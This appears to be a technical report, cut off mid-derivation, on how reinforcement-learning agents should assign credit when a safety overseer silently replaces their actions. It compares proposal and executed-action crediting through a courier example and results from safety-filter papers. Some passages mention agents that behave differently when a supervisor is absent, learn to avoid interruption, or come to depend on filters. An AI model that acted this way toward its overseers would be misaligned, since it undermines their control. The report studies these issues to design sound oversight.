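# Which action an agent should learn from when an overseer silently replaces it

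## Proposed actions, executed actions and silent overrides

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and shifts toward the actions that led to higher rewards. When the agent steers a car or recommends a drug, engineers usually add an overseer, either a person or safety software, that can replace an action before it takes effect, often without telling the agent.

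An *override*, in which the overseer replaces the agent's action with another, makes the training record ambiguous. Suppose the agent chose action A (the *proposed* action), the overseer had B carried out instead (the *executed* action), and a reward of 4 came back. B produced the reward, but A was the agent's decision, and training is meant to improve the agent's decisions. The algorithm has to record the reward next to an action, and standard algorithms assume there is only one candidate. *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (2022), which trains a vehicle to drive laps under a supervisor, says the override breaks the link between state, action and next state.

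The problem also occurs in advertising and medicine. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi, 2016) mentions sales teams whose hand-written rules overrule the algorithm that picks which advertisement to show. In medicine the problem arose decades earlier, because patients in a trial may take a different treatment from the one assigned, or none. *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) traces the distinction between assignment and receipt back to Zelen's trial designs and to Bloom's work on people who never attend the programme a study has assigned them to. Sommer and Zeger called the effect of assigning a treatment "programmatic effectiveness" and the effect of receiving it "biologic efficacy".

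### Where the action enters the learning rule

At each step the agent observes the *state* $s$ of its surroundings, takes an *action* $a$, receives a *reward* $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent aims to maximise its total future reward, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ a little below 1, which makes a reward count for less with every step of delay. The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total after taking $a$ in $s$ and then following the policy.

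Q-learning, one of the classic algorithms, keeps a table of action values and corrects one entry after every step. In the notation of Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

The bracket holds the difference between what the agent has just found (the reward, plus the value of the best action open to it in the new state) and what the table held before. The learning rate $\eta$, say 0.1, fixes how much of that difference to absorb. Sarsa, whose name spells out the sequence $s, a, r, s', a'$, changes a single term. In place of the best next action it puts the next action that the agent in fact takes:

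$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr].$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) retells a textbook exercise in which an agent has to cross a grid whose shortest route runs along the edge of a cliff. The agent sometimes moves at random so that it keeps exploring. Q-learning learns the route along the edge because its values describe an agent that always takes its best action, and during training the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa learns a safer route farther from the edge because its values include the random moves. Those moves are overrides of a sort, since something other than the agent's preference picked the action, and the two algorithms differ in whether their values account for them.

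Sarsa is an *on-policy* algorithm, which means it needs data from the policy it evaluates. Q-learning is *off-policy*, so it can learn from steps chosen by an older version of the agent, a different controller or a person.

Another family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. The policy is then usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and the policy gradient theorem gives the direction in which to move them so that the expected total reward $J$ rises:

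$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{\,s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[\,Q(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\bigr].$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ points toward parameters that make $a$ more probable, and the factor $Q(s,a)$ makes the update larger when $a$ turns out well. In practice, one subtracts a baseline from $Q(s,a)$ so that actions worse than the average for that state become less probable. The true values are unknown, so most methods train a second network, called the *critic*, to estimate them, and the policy network is called the *actor*. Two of these actor-critic methods are common in work on overrides. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is on-policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy and learns from a replay buffer of past steps.

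Each of these formulas has a slot for an action $a$. Q-learning has one slot for an action already taken, and Sarsa has two. In the policy gradient, the subscript $a\sim\pi_\theta$ requires that the policy itself drew the action. When an overseer replaces actions, it is no longer obvious which action goes into the slot, and even the definition of an algorithm can become ambiguous. Langlois and Everitt (2021) point out in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that Sarsa's next action $a'$ could mean the one drawn from the policy or the one that reaches the environment, and that these make two different algorithms.

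### How overseers replace actions

Langlois and Everitt describe every kind of override with one function, $P_A(a\mid \pi, s)$: the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. Without an overseer, it equals $\pi(a\mid s)$. The function can also represent a damaged motor, a policy that lost precision when engineers compressed it to fit cheap hardware, or an overseer who inspects the policy network's internals before letting the agent proceed.

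*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 published systems by what they do to the agent's action. In *replacement*, the software checks the proposed action and, if it cannot verify that the action is safe, executes a different one, which need not be related to the proposal. The substitute may come from a failsafe controller that brakes or hovers, or the software may draw it at random from the actions it has verified. If computing the full set of safe actions takes too long, only the failsafe controller is workable. This controller has a drawback for learning because, once it takes over, the executed action no longer depends on the policy, and many different unsafe proposals can lead to the same executed action (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026).

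*Projection* stays closer to the agent's wish. For a proposal $a$ the filter solves

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{\hat a}\ \mathrm{dist}(a,\hat a)\quad\text{subject to } \hat a \text{ being safe}.$$

If an agent driving a car proposes to turn the wheels by 30 degrees and anything beyond 20 is unsafe, projection turns them by 20. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which may not exist when the agent chooses among a few distinct options. Some recent filters combine projection with a fallback policy. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a touchdown game. Its filter takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps to search for a certified action close to the proposal, and hands control to a fallback policy if the search fails.

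The simplest projection is clipping, which hardly looks like oversight. A typical policy for a robot arm can output any number, but the motor accepts only a limited range, so the control software replaces any number outside the range with the nearest limit. This silently overrides the policy's action. According to *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (2018), the policy is then usually trained as if no clipping had happened.

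Human overseers tend to override several actions in a row. In a *takeover*, a person takes control for several steps, so the executed actions come from someone whose observations and habits differ from the agent's. An *interruption* also suspends the agent's policy for a time, but replaces it with a fixed alternative, such as standing still. Langlois and Everitt recount that Orseau and Armstrong studied this kind of interruption to find out which algorithms learn to avoid it.

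The type of override also determines which actions the log contains. Krasowski and colleagues observe that projection concentrates executed actions along the boundary of the safe set, because it moves every unsafe proposal there, while a failsafe controller over-represents the action it tends to choose. Random replacement spreads the extra trials evenly over the safe actions, which helps exploration but means running many actions for which the agent had no preference.

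*Action masking* can give the same protection without creating the mismatch. The software works out the permitted actions first, and the agent chooses only among those. Say the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask forbids the first. The mask rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4, the agent draws one of them, and the environment receives that action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) makes the same distinction between two types of *shield*, or safety filter. A post-shield overwrites the agent's action, and a pre-shield limits what the agent may choose. Masking is more demanding than replacement by a failsafe because it requires computing a reasonably large permitted set in every state before the agent acts, whereas replacement only requires checking one proposal. The proposed and executed actions also match when actions are discrete, but not always when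 they are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues built a mask for continuous actions that squeezes the agent's output into the safe range, so the policy's output differs from the value sent to the motor whenever the safe range is narrower than the full one.

### What "silent" can mean

An override can be hidden from the training algorithm, the agent, or both. Four arrangements are worth distinguishing because they leave the trainer with different options.

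Sometimes the log records only proposals. If nobody reports which advertisement went on screen, the advertising algorithm has only its own recommendation and a count of clicks, so the trainer has to credit every reward to the proposal. One reasonable defence of this is that the override can be counted as part of the environment rather than the agent. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats clipping this way, so the action is the number before it is clipped.

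The log may instead hold only executed actions, recorded as if the agent had chosen them, as would happen with a recorder wired to the motors. This is probably the most dangerous arrangement, because nothing in the data shows that the proposed actions are missing. An on-policy algorithm will treat the overseer's actions as samples from its own policy, and the condition $a\sim\pi_\theta$ will fail without any error message.

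In much recent work on safety filters, the trainer has access to both the proposed and the executed action, but the policy's inputs don't show whether an override occurred. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, stores both actions in its replay buffer, along with the state, the reward and the next state. An engineer can therefore choose which action to credit by editing one line of code.

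Finally, someone can tell the agent about the oversight, either before or after it acts. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test environment where the agent is told beforehand, because its observations show whether a supervisor is present. Taking a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty when the supervisor is there and no penalty otherwise, and the designers want the agent to take the long way round in both cases. That supervisor punishes the agent rather than overriding it, but an agent could be told about overrides in the same way. Della Penna and colleagues study a setting where the learner sees which action took place only after making its choice, too late to change the choice but in time to use the information in its update.

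In this report, a *silent override* is one that does not appear in the agent's observations, whether or not the trainer has a record of it.

### The courier example

A delivery robot at a junction picks one of three roads. The fast road gives a reward of 10, the slow road 4 and the back street 8. Whenever the robot proposes the fast road, an overseer flips a coin and, on heads, sends the robot down the slow road instead. The overseer never changes the other two choices, and nothing in the robot's inputs reveals the coin flip. Each run is a single decision with no next state, so the value of an action is the average of the rewards recorded under it.

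Under the rule that credits proposals, the entry for the fast road records a reward of 10 on half the runs and 4 on the other half, for an average of $0.5\times 10 + 0.5\times 4 = 7$. Under the rule that credits executed actions, runs on which the robot proposed fast but drove slow go into the entry for the slow road. The fast entry then contains only the runs that the overseer let through, all with a reward of 10.

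| Road | Reward when driven | Learned value, crediting proposals | Learned value, crediting executed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Slow | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Back street | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the robot learns from the proposals column, it takes the back street and earns 8. If it learns from the executed column, it keeps proposing the fast road, which it values at 10, and earns 7 on average. It loses a point per run for as long as the arrangement lasts, however much data it collects. Suppose the fast entry is 10, the learning rate is 0.1, and the overseer overrides the next run, which returns a reward of 4. Crediting the proposal lowers the fast entry to 9.4. Crediting the executed action changes neither entry, because the slow entry is already 4. The entry that determines whether the robot proposes the fast road therefore never reflects the lower rewards from overridden runs.

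The executed column is not wrong, since driving the fast road really is worth 10. The mistake is to treat the value of *driving* the road as the value of *proposing* it. Della Penna distinguishes two targets: the value of a recommendation policy in the current workflow, overrides included, and the value of a treatment policy when every choice takes effect as given. The two are equal when there are no overrides, which may be why the standard algorithms do not distinguish them. In the courier's case they rank the roads differently, and which ranking is useful depends on whether the overseer stays. If it leaves after training, the robot that learned from proposals will keep taking the back street for 8 when it could earn 10 on the fast road. Della Penna concludes that one should choose the target before the algorithm, and that seems right here too.

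Overrides can also add value, which the coin-flipping example does not show. In another of Della Penna's examples, either of two treatments is equally likely to be right for a patient, and only the clinician can tell which. If the algorithm recommends leaving the decision to the clinician, treatment succeeds every time, whereas any rule it could use to choose the treatment itself succeeds half the time. A learner that credited outcomes only to the treatments given could not record that deferring to the clinician was the best proposal.

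### What the record can credit

One answer is to credit the outcome to the action the agent proposed. *FAITH* (2026), a safety-filter method tested on humanoids and other systems, does this for the policy that performs the task. PPO updates that policy using the probabilities of the proposed actions and the returns of the filtered runs.

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* does the opposite, training its critic on the value of the executed action. The two methods date from the same year and do not really conflict, because the second builds on SAC, an off-policy algorithm. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) states the general rule that an on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, while an off-policy algorithm may either do the same or treat the filter as an expert and store the filter's action. This rule determines which actions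 an algorithm can learn from, but not whether the resulting agent will behave well. The courier earned less when it learned from the executed column, even though its algorithm had not malfunctioned.

A trainer can credit both actions in several ways. It might enter the reward of an overridden run twice, once under the proposal and once under the executed action, and the reward of any other run only once. In the courier's case that gives 7, 4 and 8, so the robot takes the back street. The trainer can also use the two actions for different purposes. To estimate future reward, the Koopman method draws a proposal for the next state, filters it and takes the value of the resulting action, while the term in SAC that rewards exploration still uses the probability of the proposal. Krasowski and colleagues compare four record formats, one of which stores both versions of an overridden step.

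The remaining option is to discard overridden steps and credit neither action. Della Penna and colleagues call this rule *Comply*, since it counts a reward only when the executed action matches the chosen one. They call crediting the proposed action *Chosen* and crediting the executed action *Actual*. They conclude that the best of the three depends on how the people in the trial respond to advice, which the learner does not know at the outset. For the courier, discarding yields 10, 4 and 8, the same figures as crediting executed actions. The robot goes back to proposing the fast road because the discarded runs were the only evidence of what the overseer does to that proposal.

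## Learning from the proposed action

The case for crediting the proposed action starts from the idea that the overseer is part of the agent's environment. The agent can only send out an action and receive a reward and a new state. On this view, a filter that replaces the action is like a slippery floor or a weak motor. If the agent proposes A, and the overseer substitutes B and B earns a reward of 4, the agent should credit that reward to proposing A.

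### The altered transition rule

Write $P(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$, when carried out in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train robots whose overseer replaces risky proposals with an action $a^{\text{rec}}$ from a second policy. The world that the learning policy faces then follows a different rule:

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a) & \text{if the overseer accepts } a \text{ in } s,\\[2pt] P(s'\mid s,a^{\text{rec}}) & \text{if the overseer rejects it.}\end{cases}$$

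The reward changes in the same way, since a rejected proposal earns the reward of the action that replaces it. When the courier credited its proposals, it learned a value of 7 for the fast road, which is the true value of proposing that road in the altered world.

Ordinary algorithms keep their convergence guarantees when the overseer is treated as part of the environment. Convergence proofs usually assume a Markov decision process, in which the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action and stay the same over time. For Q-learning, the proof also requires bounded rewards, a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace, and that every action be tried infinitely often in every state. An overseer with a fixed rule, or a fixed lottery like the courier's coin, turns one Markov decision process into another, and a logged step of state, proposal, reward and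 next state is a sample from the new one. The proof doesn't depend on where the probabilities come from, so it still holds with $P'$ in place of $P$.

Crediting the proposed action also makes exploration easier to guarantee. Agents usually explore by occasionally picking a random action. Langlois and Everitt note that this may fail when the algorithm learns from executed actions, because the overseer might never let some actions through. If the log records proposals instead, a random choice always counts as a trial of the action chosen. States that the overseer never lets the agent reach are not part of the learning problem.

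Langlois and Everitt show that an override can count as part of the environment only if it depends only on the current state and what the policy chooses there. Suppose a supervisor first runs the agent in a simulator and aborts the real task if the agent misbehaved in simulation. Whether a proposed action takes effect in the real task then depends on what the policy chose in the simulator, and no transition rule of the form $P'(s'\mid s,a)$ can express that.

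### Two data stores in Recovery RL

Recovery RL gives the robot two policies. The *task policy* learns only from the task reward, and the *recovery policy* learns to reduce danger. A *safety critic* estimates the discounted probability that the robot will eventually violate a constraint, for example by toppling a block. If this estimate exceeds a threshold for the action the task policy proposes, the recovery policy supplies the action instead. The critic and the recovery policy both train in advance on recorded violations.

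After each step, the algorithm writes to two data stores. The task policy's store gets the state, the proposed action, the reward and the next state. The store for the safety critic and the recovery policy gets the executed action instead, with a label showing whether the robot violated a constraint.

The safety critic needs to learn from the executed action. Suppose it were trained on proposed actions instead, and the task policy proposed a lunge at the blocks that the recovery policy then prevented. The data would record the lunge as harmless, so the critic would lower its estimate of the risk and eventually let a lunge through. The argument for crediting proposals therefore applies only to a component whose output passes through the overseer, and not to the safety critic, which is part of the overseer.

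The task policy trains with SAC, which is off-policy, so its store could also have held executed actions. Thananjeyan and colleagues tried this on a simulated task called object extraction, in which a gripper has to lift a red block out from among others. Tilting any block by 15 degrees counts as a violation and ends the episode. All versions started with 20,000 recorded steps for the safety critic, 363 of which contained violations, and 1,000 steps of successful lifting for the task policy's critic. In results averaged over ten training runs, the robot rarely completed the task when the store held executed actions. Replacing them with proposals, which the team calls relabelling, was critical to good performance.

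They explain that without relabelling, the task policy never learns what its own proposals lead to. When it proposes an unsafe action, the recovery policy takes a different one, and the data pairs the reward with that replacement action. Nothing in the data discourages the unsafe proposal, so the task policy can keep making it indefinitely. The courier had the same problem when it learned from executed actions.

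This is strong evidence about one task and one system, but relabelling doesn't seem to be necessary everywhere. Shithil and Liu (2026) build on the same design in *SEVI* but store the executed transition for the task policy. Their safety critic also estimates its own uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is too high. A real robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector in three separate three-hour sessions, and the final policies succeeded in 83% of attempts on average. In the one session for which they plot the learning curve, overrides became less frequent as the policy improved. If the explanation from Recovery RL always held, the policy should have kept triggering overrides.

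A likely reason for the difference is that SEVI's task policy had better examples to learn from. It trained on 50 successful demonstrations as well as its own experience, and its recovery policy came from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm out of trouble, so even the substituted actions may have been worth learning from. Shithil and Liu did not run a relabelled version, so we don't know whether it would have learned faster. They mention that control can switch repeatedly between the two policies early in training, when the task policy keeps proposing actions that the critic rejects.

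### When the filter costs nothing

An algorithm can converge to a mediocre policy if the overseer rules out the good ones. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that the right safety filter does not reduce the learned policy's performance, although researchers have often assumed that such filters do.

The safe set is the largest set of states from which some policy can forever avoid a specified set of failures, such as collisions. An action is safe if every state it might lead to is in the safe set. A *perfect* filter always outputs a safe action and passes every safe proposal through unchanged. The second requirement makes the filter no stricter than it needs to be, and the theorem depends on it. The theorem also assumes that every training episode starts inside the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment,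 the rewards and the filter do not change over time.

Under these assumptions, the agent never fails during training, whatever it proposes. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place, provided it still explores enough. The best policy with the filter earns as much reward as the best policy that never does anything unsafe.

The proof of the last claim is short. Let $\varphi(s,a)$ be the action that leaves the filter when $a$ goes in, and let $V(s')$ be the value of the next state. Then

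$$\max_{a}\Bigl\{r\bigl(s,\varphi(s,a)\bigr)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,\varphi(s,a)\bigr]\Bigr\}=\max_{\tilde a\ \text{safe}}\Bigl\{r(s,\tilde a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s')\mid s,\tilde a\bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

On the left, the agent may propose any action and the filter corrects it, while on the right the agent may choose only among safe actions. The two maxima are equal because the filter never outputs an unsafe action and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, repeatedly applying either side to any initial guess for $V$ converges to a single solution, so the optimal values are the same in every safe state.

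If the filter also blocks some safe actions, the left side has fewer actions to choose from and may be lower. The courier example shows this, assuming the fast road is safe. Learning from proposals still finds the best choice available under the coin, the back street at 8. The best safe choice is the fast road at 10, but no proposal reliably gets the courier onto it.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with a simulated car. One of their filters simulates the outcome of each proposed action and checks that a fallback policy could still bring the car to a stop. With that filter, the car committed no violations in five training runs per task, and its final return matched or exceeded that of SAC without a filter. A second filter, which estimates danger directly with a neural network, let some violations through. Neither filter is known to be perfect in the theorem's sense, so the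 results agree with the theorem but don't test it closely.

*FAITH* contains a closer test, because one of its problems is simple enough to solve exactly. An object moves along a line, the agent controls its acceleration, and the reward is highest outside the stretch where the object is allowed to be. Returns are negative, so a return nearer zero is better. *FAITH* reports these averages, with three training runs for each learned policy:

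| Arrangement | Return | Safe runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimal controller, no learning | −219.37 | 100 |
| PPO trained behind an exact filter | −219.40 | 100 |
| FAITH: PPO trained behind a learned filter | −220.64 | 100 |
| FAITH, but the policy does not train through the filter | −230.45 | 97.52 |
| PPO behind a filter from a simplified model, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95 |
| The same filter, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0 |

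With the exact filter, PPO came within 0.03 of the best possible return, as the theorem predicts. The simplified filter, which ignores the limit on acceleration, made the agent lose about 22 points at its cautious setting and provided no protection at its permissive setting.

The fourth row shows what the policy gains from experiencing overrides during training. In a second test with a simulated car that circles inside a boundary, removing that experience cut the return from 19.20 to 8.96. Neither ablation compares logging the proposed action with logging the executed one, so neither replicates the relabelling result from Recovery RL. They support the broader claim that a policy should learn what happens to its proposals.

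FAITH's task policy learns with PPO, which needs the proposed action because each update uses the ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)},$$

where $a$ is an action drawn from the old policy. The proposal meets that description and the filter's substitute generally does not. The data division resembles the one in Recovery RL. A backup policy sometimes takes control so that the safety critic sees more kinds of situation, and those runs go only to the store that trains the critic, the backup policy and the filter. PPO never uses them.

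### What the argument assumes

The argument for crediting proposals has these steps:

1. The agent affects the world only through its proposals.
2. In a given state, a given proposal always has the same chance of leading to each outcome, overrides included.
3. The same overseer will be present when the agent is in use, and the trainer wants high reward under that overseer.
4. The quantity to learn is therefore the value of proposing an action, and pairing each outcome with the proposal estimates it directly.

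Few people would dispute that an agent acts through its proposals, except where the overseer reacts to something else about it, such as the inner workings of its network. The assumptions about the overseer are more doubtful, because some filters are used only in training and human overseers change their minds. Even when every step of the argument holds, the learned values can favour states where nobody is watching, because they include the reward lost to overrides.

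### Dependence on the filter

Suppose there is a fourth road, which ends at a collapsed bridge, and the overseer sends the courier down the back street whenever it proposes that road. Proposing the bridge road then earns 8 every time, the same as proposing the back street. A courier that learns from its proposals values the two equally, which is correct while the overseer is there, but once the overseer leaves, the courier may take the bridge road and drive off the bridge.

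Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, measured a failure of this kind. Three simulated robots had to cross an arena with four obstacles, while a central filter made the smallest corrections that would prevent collisions. The robots trained with SAC behind the filter, then ran without it. They reached all their goals but collided in 98.3% of episodes.

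Gadipudi and colleagues give two reasons. First, the filter hides the consequences of unsafe proposals, because it replaces many proposals with the same corrected action (action aliasing), which leads to the same outcome. Second, it keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy has no experience of the situations it will meet once the filter is removed.

Their remedies partly separate the two causes. They first replaced SAC with implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only the executed actions in the data and trains the policy to imitate the better ones. Collisions fell to 8.0% of episodes. They then generated artificial near-collision states, computed the filter's action in each, and trained the policy to imitate those actions. With this addition, neither SAC nor implicit Q-learning had any collisions in 300 episodes. Without it, both algorithms collided in every episode when the team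 grew to 16 robots. Learning from executed actions therefore helped a good deal in the original setting, but it could not make up for situations missing from the data.

A policy that trains with an overseer doesn't always come to depend on it. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also describe the recovery policy as part of the task policy's environment. They trained a robot to reach a target among obstacles, then switched off the overrides. The task policy incurred a cost of 8.0 for entering unsafe areas, compared with 15.84 for a policy trained without an overseer, and collected slightly more reward.

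The two results probably differ because the overrides affected the task differently. Wang and colleagues' recovery policy moved the robot away from danger, which often meant away from its target, so an unsafe proposal delayed the robot and reduced its reward. The filter in the three-robot experiment changed each action as little as possible, and the robots could reach their goals while relying on it. Learning from proposals discourages unsafe ones only if the overrides hurt the agent's performance on the task.

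Wang and colleagues saw a different problem when overrides set the robot back. It got stuck at the edge of the recovery zone, with the task policy pushing it toward the target and the recovery policy pushing it back, sometimes even after both policies had converged. In the altered world, where overrides are part of the environment, those proposals earn little reward, and an optimal policy would find a way round the obstacle. But the convergence proofs only guarantee an optimal policy for a table of values under ideal conditions, and a neural network can converge to a worse one.

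The simplest way to handle a policy's dependence on its filter is to keep the filter. Oh and colleagues recommend deploying the policy with the filter used in training, and *Turning Safety into Competence* treats this as essential because its robots learn strategies that avoid needless overrides by that filter. Keeping the filter is not always practical. For 20 robots, Gadipudi and colleagues' central filter needs every robot's position and proposed action, and it takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available. Each robot's own policy takes 0.6 milliseconds.

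### An overseer that changes

The proofs require the overseer to treat the same proposal the same way throughout training. Recovery RL doesn't meet this condition, because its safety critic and recovery policy continue to learn while the task policy trains. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the altered transition rule can change even within an episode, and that the usual guarantees carry over only if it stays fixed after pretraining. Freezing the overseer at that point would restore the guarantees, and in their object-extraction test it hurt performance much less than skipping the pretraining did. FAITH instead holds the filter fixed only during each update of the task policy.

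Nobody can freeze a human overseer. A person may tire, become stricter after an accident, or relax as the agent earns trust. Let the courier's overseer intervene with probability $p$. Proposing the fast road is then worth

$$10(1-p)+4p=10-6p,$$

which exceeds the back street's 8 whenever $p$ is below one third. At $p=\tfrac12$ the courier learns a value of 7 and switches to the back street. If the overseer later relaxes to $p=\tfrac15$, the fast road is worth 8.8, but the entry still holds 7 and the courier no longer proposes the road that would correct it. It has to go on trying the fast road occasionally, and the learning rate must not shrink so far that new evidence stops counting.

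A gradual change of this sort is manageable if it is unrelated to the agent. It is harder to handle if the overseer relaxes because the agent has behaved well. The chance of an override then depends on how the policy has acted in other states, which violates Langlois and Everitt's condition for treating the override as part of the environment.

### Values for actions that never happened

Recording a reward of 4 for the fast road when the courier drove the slow one is accurate as long as the entry stands for proposing the fast road rather than driving it. The table becomes misleading when someone later reads it as a guide to the roads themselves, or moves it to a robot with a different overseer.

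Crediting proposals also leaves some information unused. Every overridden run shows the courier the reward for taking the slow road, yet the entry for that road doesn't change. With three roads the loss is trivial, but it may be too great for a robot that needs thousands of trials. Recovery RL's second store keeps the executed actions, though only to estimate danger. A task critic that learned from executed actions could use the overridden runs to value the slow road, and what it learned about the roads would remain true under a new overseer.

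## Learning from the executed action, and the bias this can cause

A critic trained on executed actions can use the overridden runs, because the slow road earns 4 whatever the courier proposed. If the courier proposes the fast road 100 times, it will drive the slow road about 50 times, and each of those runs is a valid measurement of what the slow road earns.

Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that shares its title with Murphy's, states this as an "executed-action principle": the learning target must match the action that affected the system. Bista warns that a critic trained on proposals attributes outcomes to actions that were never executed, and lists this as the likely cause when a critic behind a safety filter learns wrong action values. The advice is sound for a critic meant to estimate the value of the actions themselves rather than the value of proposing them.

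Recent methods built on SAC follow the principle. *SAFTER* (2026), for example, trains its critic on the executed action and, like the Koopman method, filters the next proposal before valuing it. Logging only the executed action is less common outside the off-policy methods. Of the 17 general-purpose methods that replace or project actions in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, eleven train on the proposal, some with a penalty added, and two on the executed action.

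### The original shield

One of those two is the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). The shield is a program computed in advance from a rough model of the environment and a set of safety rules. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The shield checks each action the agent proposes and replaces only those that could lead to a violation. The agent doesn't need to know that the shield exists.

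After an override, the agent receives the executed action and its reward and updates the value of that action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options for the rejected proposal. The agent can record a punishment for it or record the same reward a second time. The second option is the double entry that gave the courier values of 7, 4 and 8. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training because the trained policy may still propose unsafe actions.

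The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one. If all three actions on a list are unsafe, the shield picks a fourth, and the agent can make four updates from a single step. In one test, a robot on a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two regions while avoiding a moving opponent. Only the version with three ranked actions and no punishment found the best route. In a driving simulation, a shielded agent without punishment learned faster than an unshielded one and never crashed. In an Atari submarine game, the shield prevented the specified violations and left the score about the same.

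These results support recording something for the rejected proposal as well as the executed action. They don't show how much the entry for the proposal contributed, because no version recorded the executed action alone. The shielded agents also all learned action values, through Q-learning, deep Q-learning, or Sarsa. Algorithms that adjust the policy directly behave quite differently when they learn from the executed action.

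### A gradient with the wrong sign

Remove the back street, so that the courier chooses between the fast road, worth 10, and the slow road, worth 4. It proposes the fast road with probability $p$, and the overseer replaces that proposal with probability $q$. The policy has one parameter, the log-odds of proposing fast:

$$\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \frac{dp}{d\theta}=p(1-p).$$

The average reward under oversight is

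$$J=p\bigl[(1-q)\cdot 10+q\cdot 4\bigr]+(1-p)\cdot 4=4+p(1-q)(10-4),$$

and its gradient is therefore

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)(1-q)(10-4).$$

With $p=q=0.5$, this equals 0.75. The gradient is positive, so the courier should propose the fast road more often.

The algorithm can't compute $J$ and has to estimate the gradient from logged runs. It multiplies each reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the credited action, called the *score*. The score is $1-p$ for the fast road and $-p$ for the slow road, or $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ here. There are three kinds of run, and each contributes its probability times its reward times its score:

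| Run | Probability | Reward | Contribution, crediting the proposal | Contribution, crediting the executed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes fast, drives fast | 0.25 | 10 | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Proposes fast, drives slow | 0.25 | 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Proposes slow, drives slow | 0.50 | 4 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Total | | | **+0.75** | **−0.25** |

Crediting the proposal gives the true gradient, but crediting the executed action gives −0.25, so the courier learns to propose the fast road less often, even though proposing it earns 7 on average and proposing the slow road earns 4.

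The whole error comes from the overridden runs. Their score changes from $1-p$ to $-p$, a drop of exactly 1 whatever the value of $p$. They occur with probability $pq$ and carry the slow road's reward, so the bias is

$$-\,pq\times 4=-1.$$

More data will not remove this bias, because it is the same on average in every batch. With $q=0.5$, the biased gradient is $p(1-3p)$, which is positive when $p$ is below one third and negative when it is above. Training therefore settles at a policy that proposes the fast road a third of the time and earns 5 per run, whereas a policy that always proposed it would earn 7.

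With the value table in the first section, the courier made the opposite mistake and proposed the fast road too often, because the overridden runs did not change that road's entry. Under a policy gradient, those runs do affect the fast road, because making one action more probable makes the others less probable. Each reward of 4 credited to the slow road makes the courier less likely to propose the fast one.

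PPO has the same bias because, at the start of each update, its ratio of new to old probability is 1 and its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. The bias is proportional to $pq$, the frequency of overrides, so it is largest while the policy still often chooses actions outside the overseer's limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), which trains PPO behind a filter, notes that a policy that ignores safety triggers the filter often, and the actions used for the gradient then differ from those executed. To reduce this mismatch, it trains the policy to need fewer corrections.

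### The error depends on where zero lies

Policy-gradient algorithms usually subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. When the policy itself drew the credited actions, this doesn't bias the gradient estimate, because the scores average to zero: $p(1-p)+(1-p)(-p)=0$. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver, 2013) shows that the baseline then affects only the estimate's variance, or how much it scatters from one batch to the next. The best constant baseline is close to the long-term average reward.

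Under executed-action credit, the scores no longer average to zero. The courier drives the fast road with probability $p(1-q)$ and the slow road otherwise, so the average score is

$$p(1-q)(1-p)-\bigl[1-p(1-q)\bigr]p=-pq.$$

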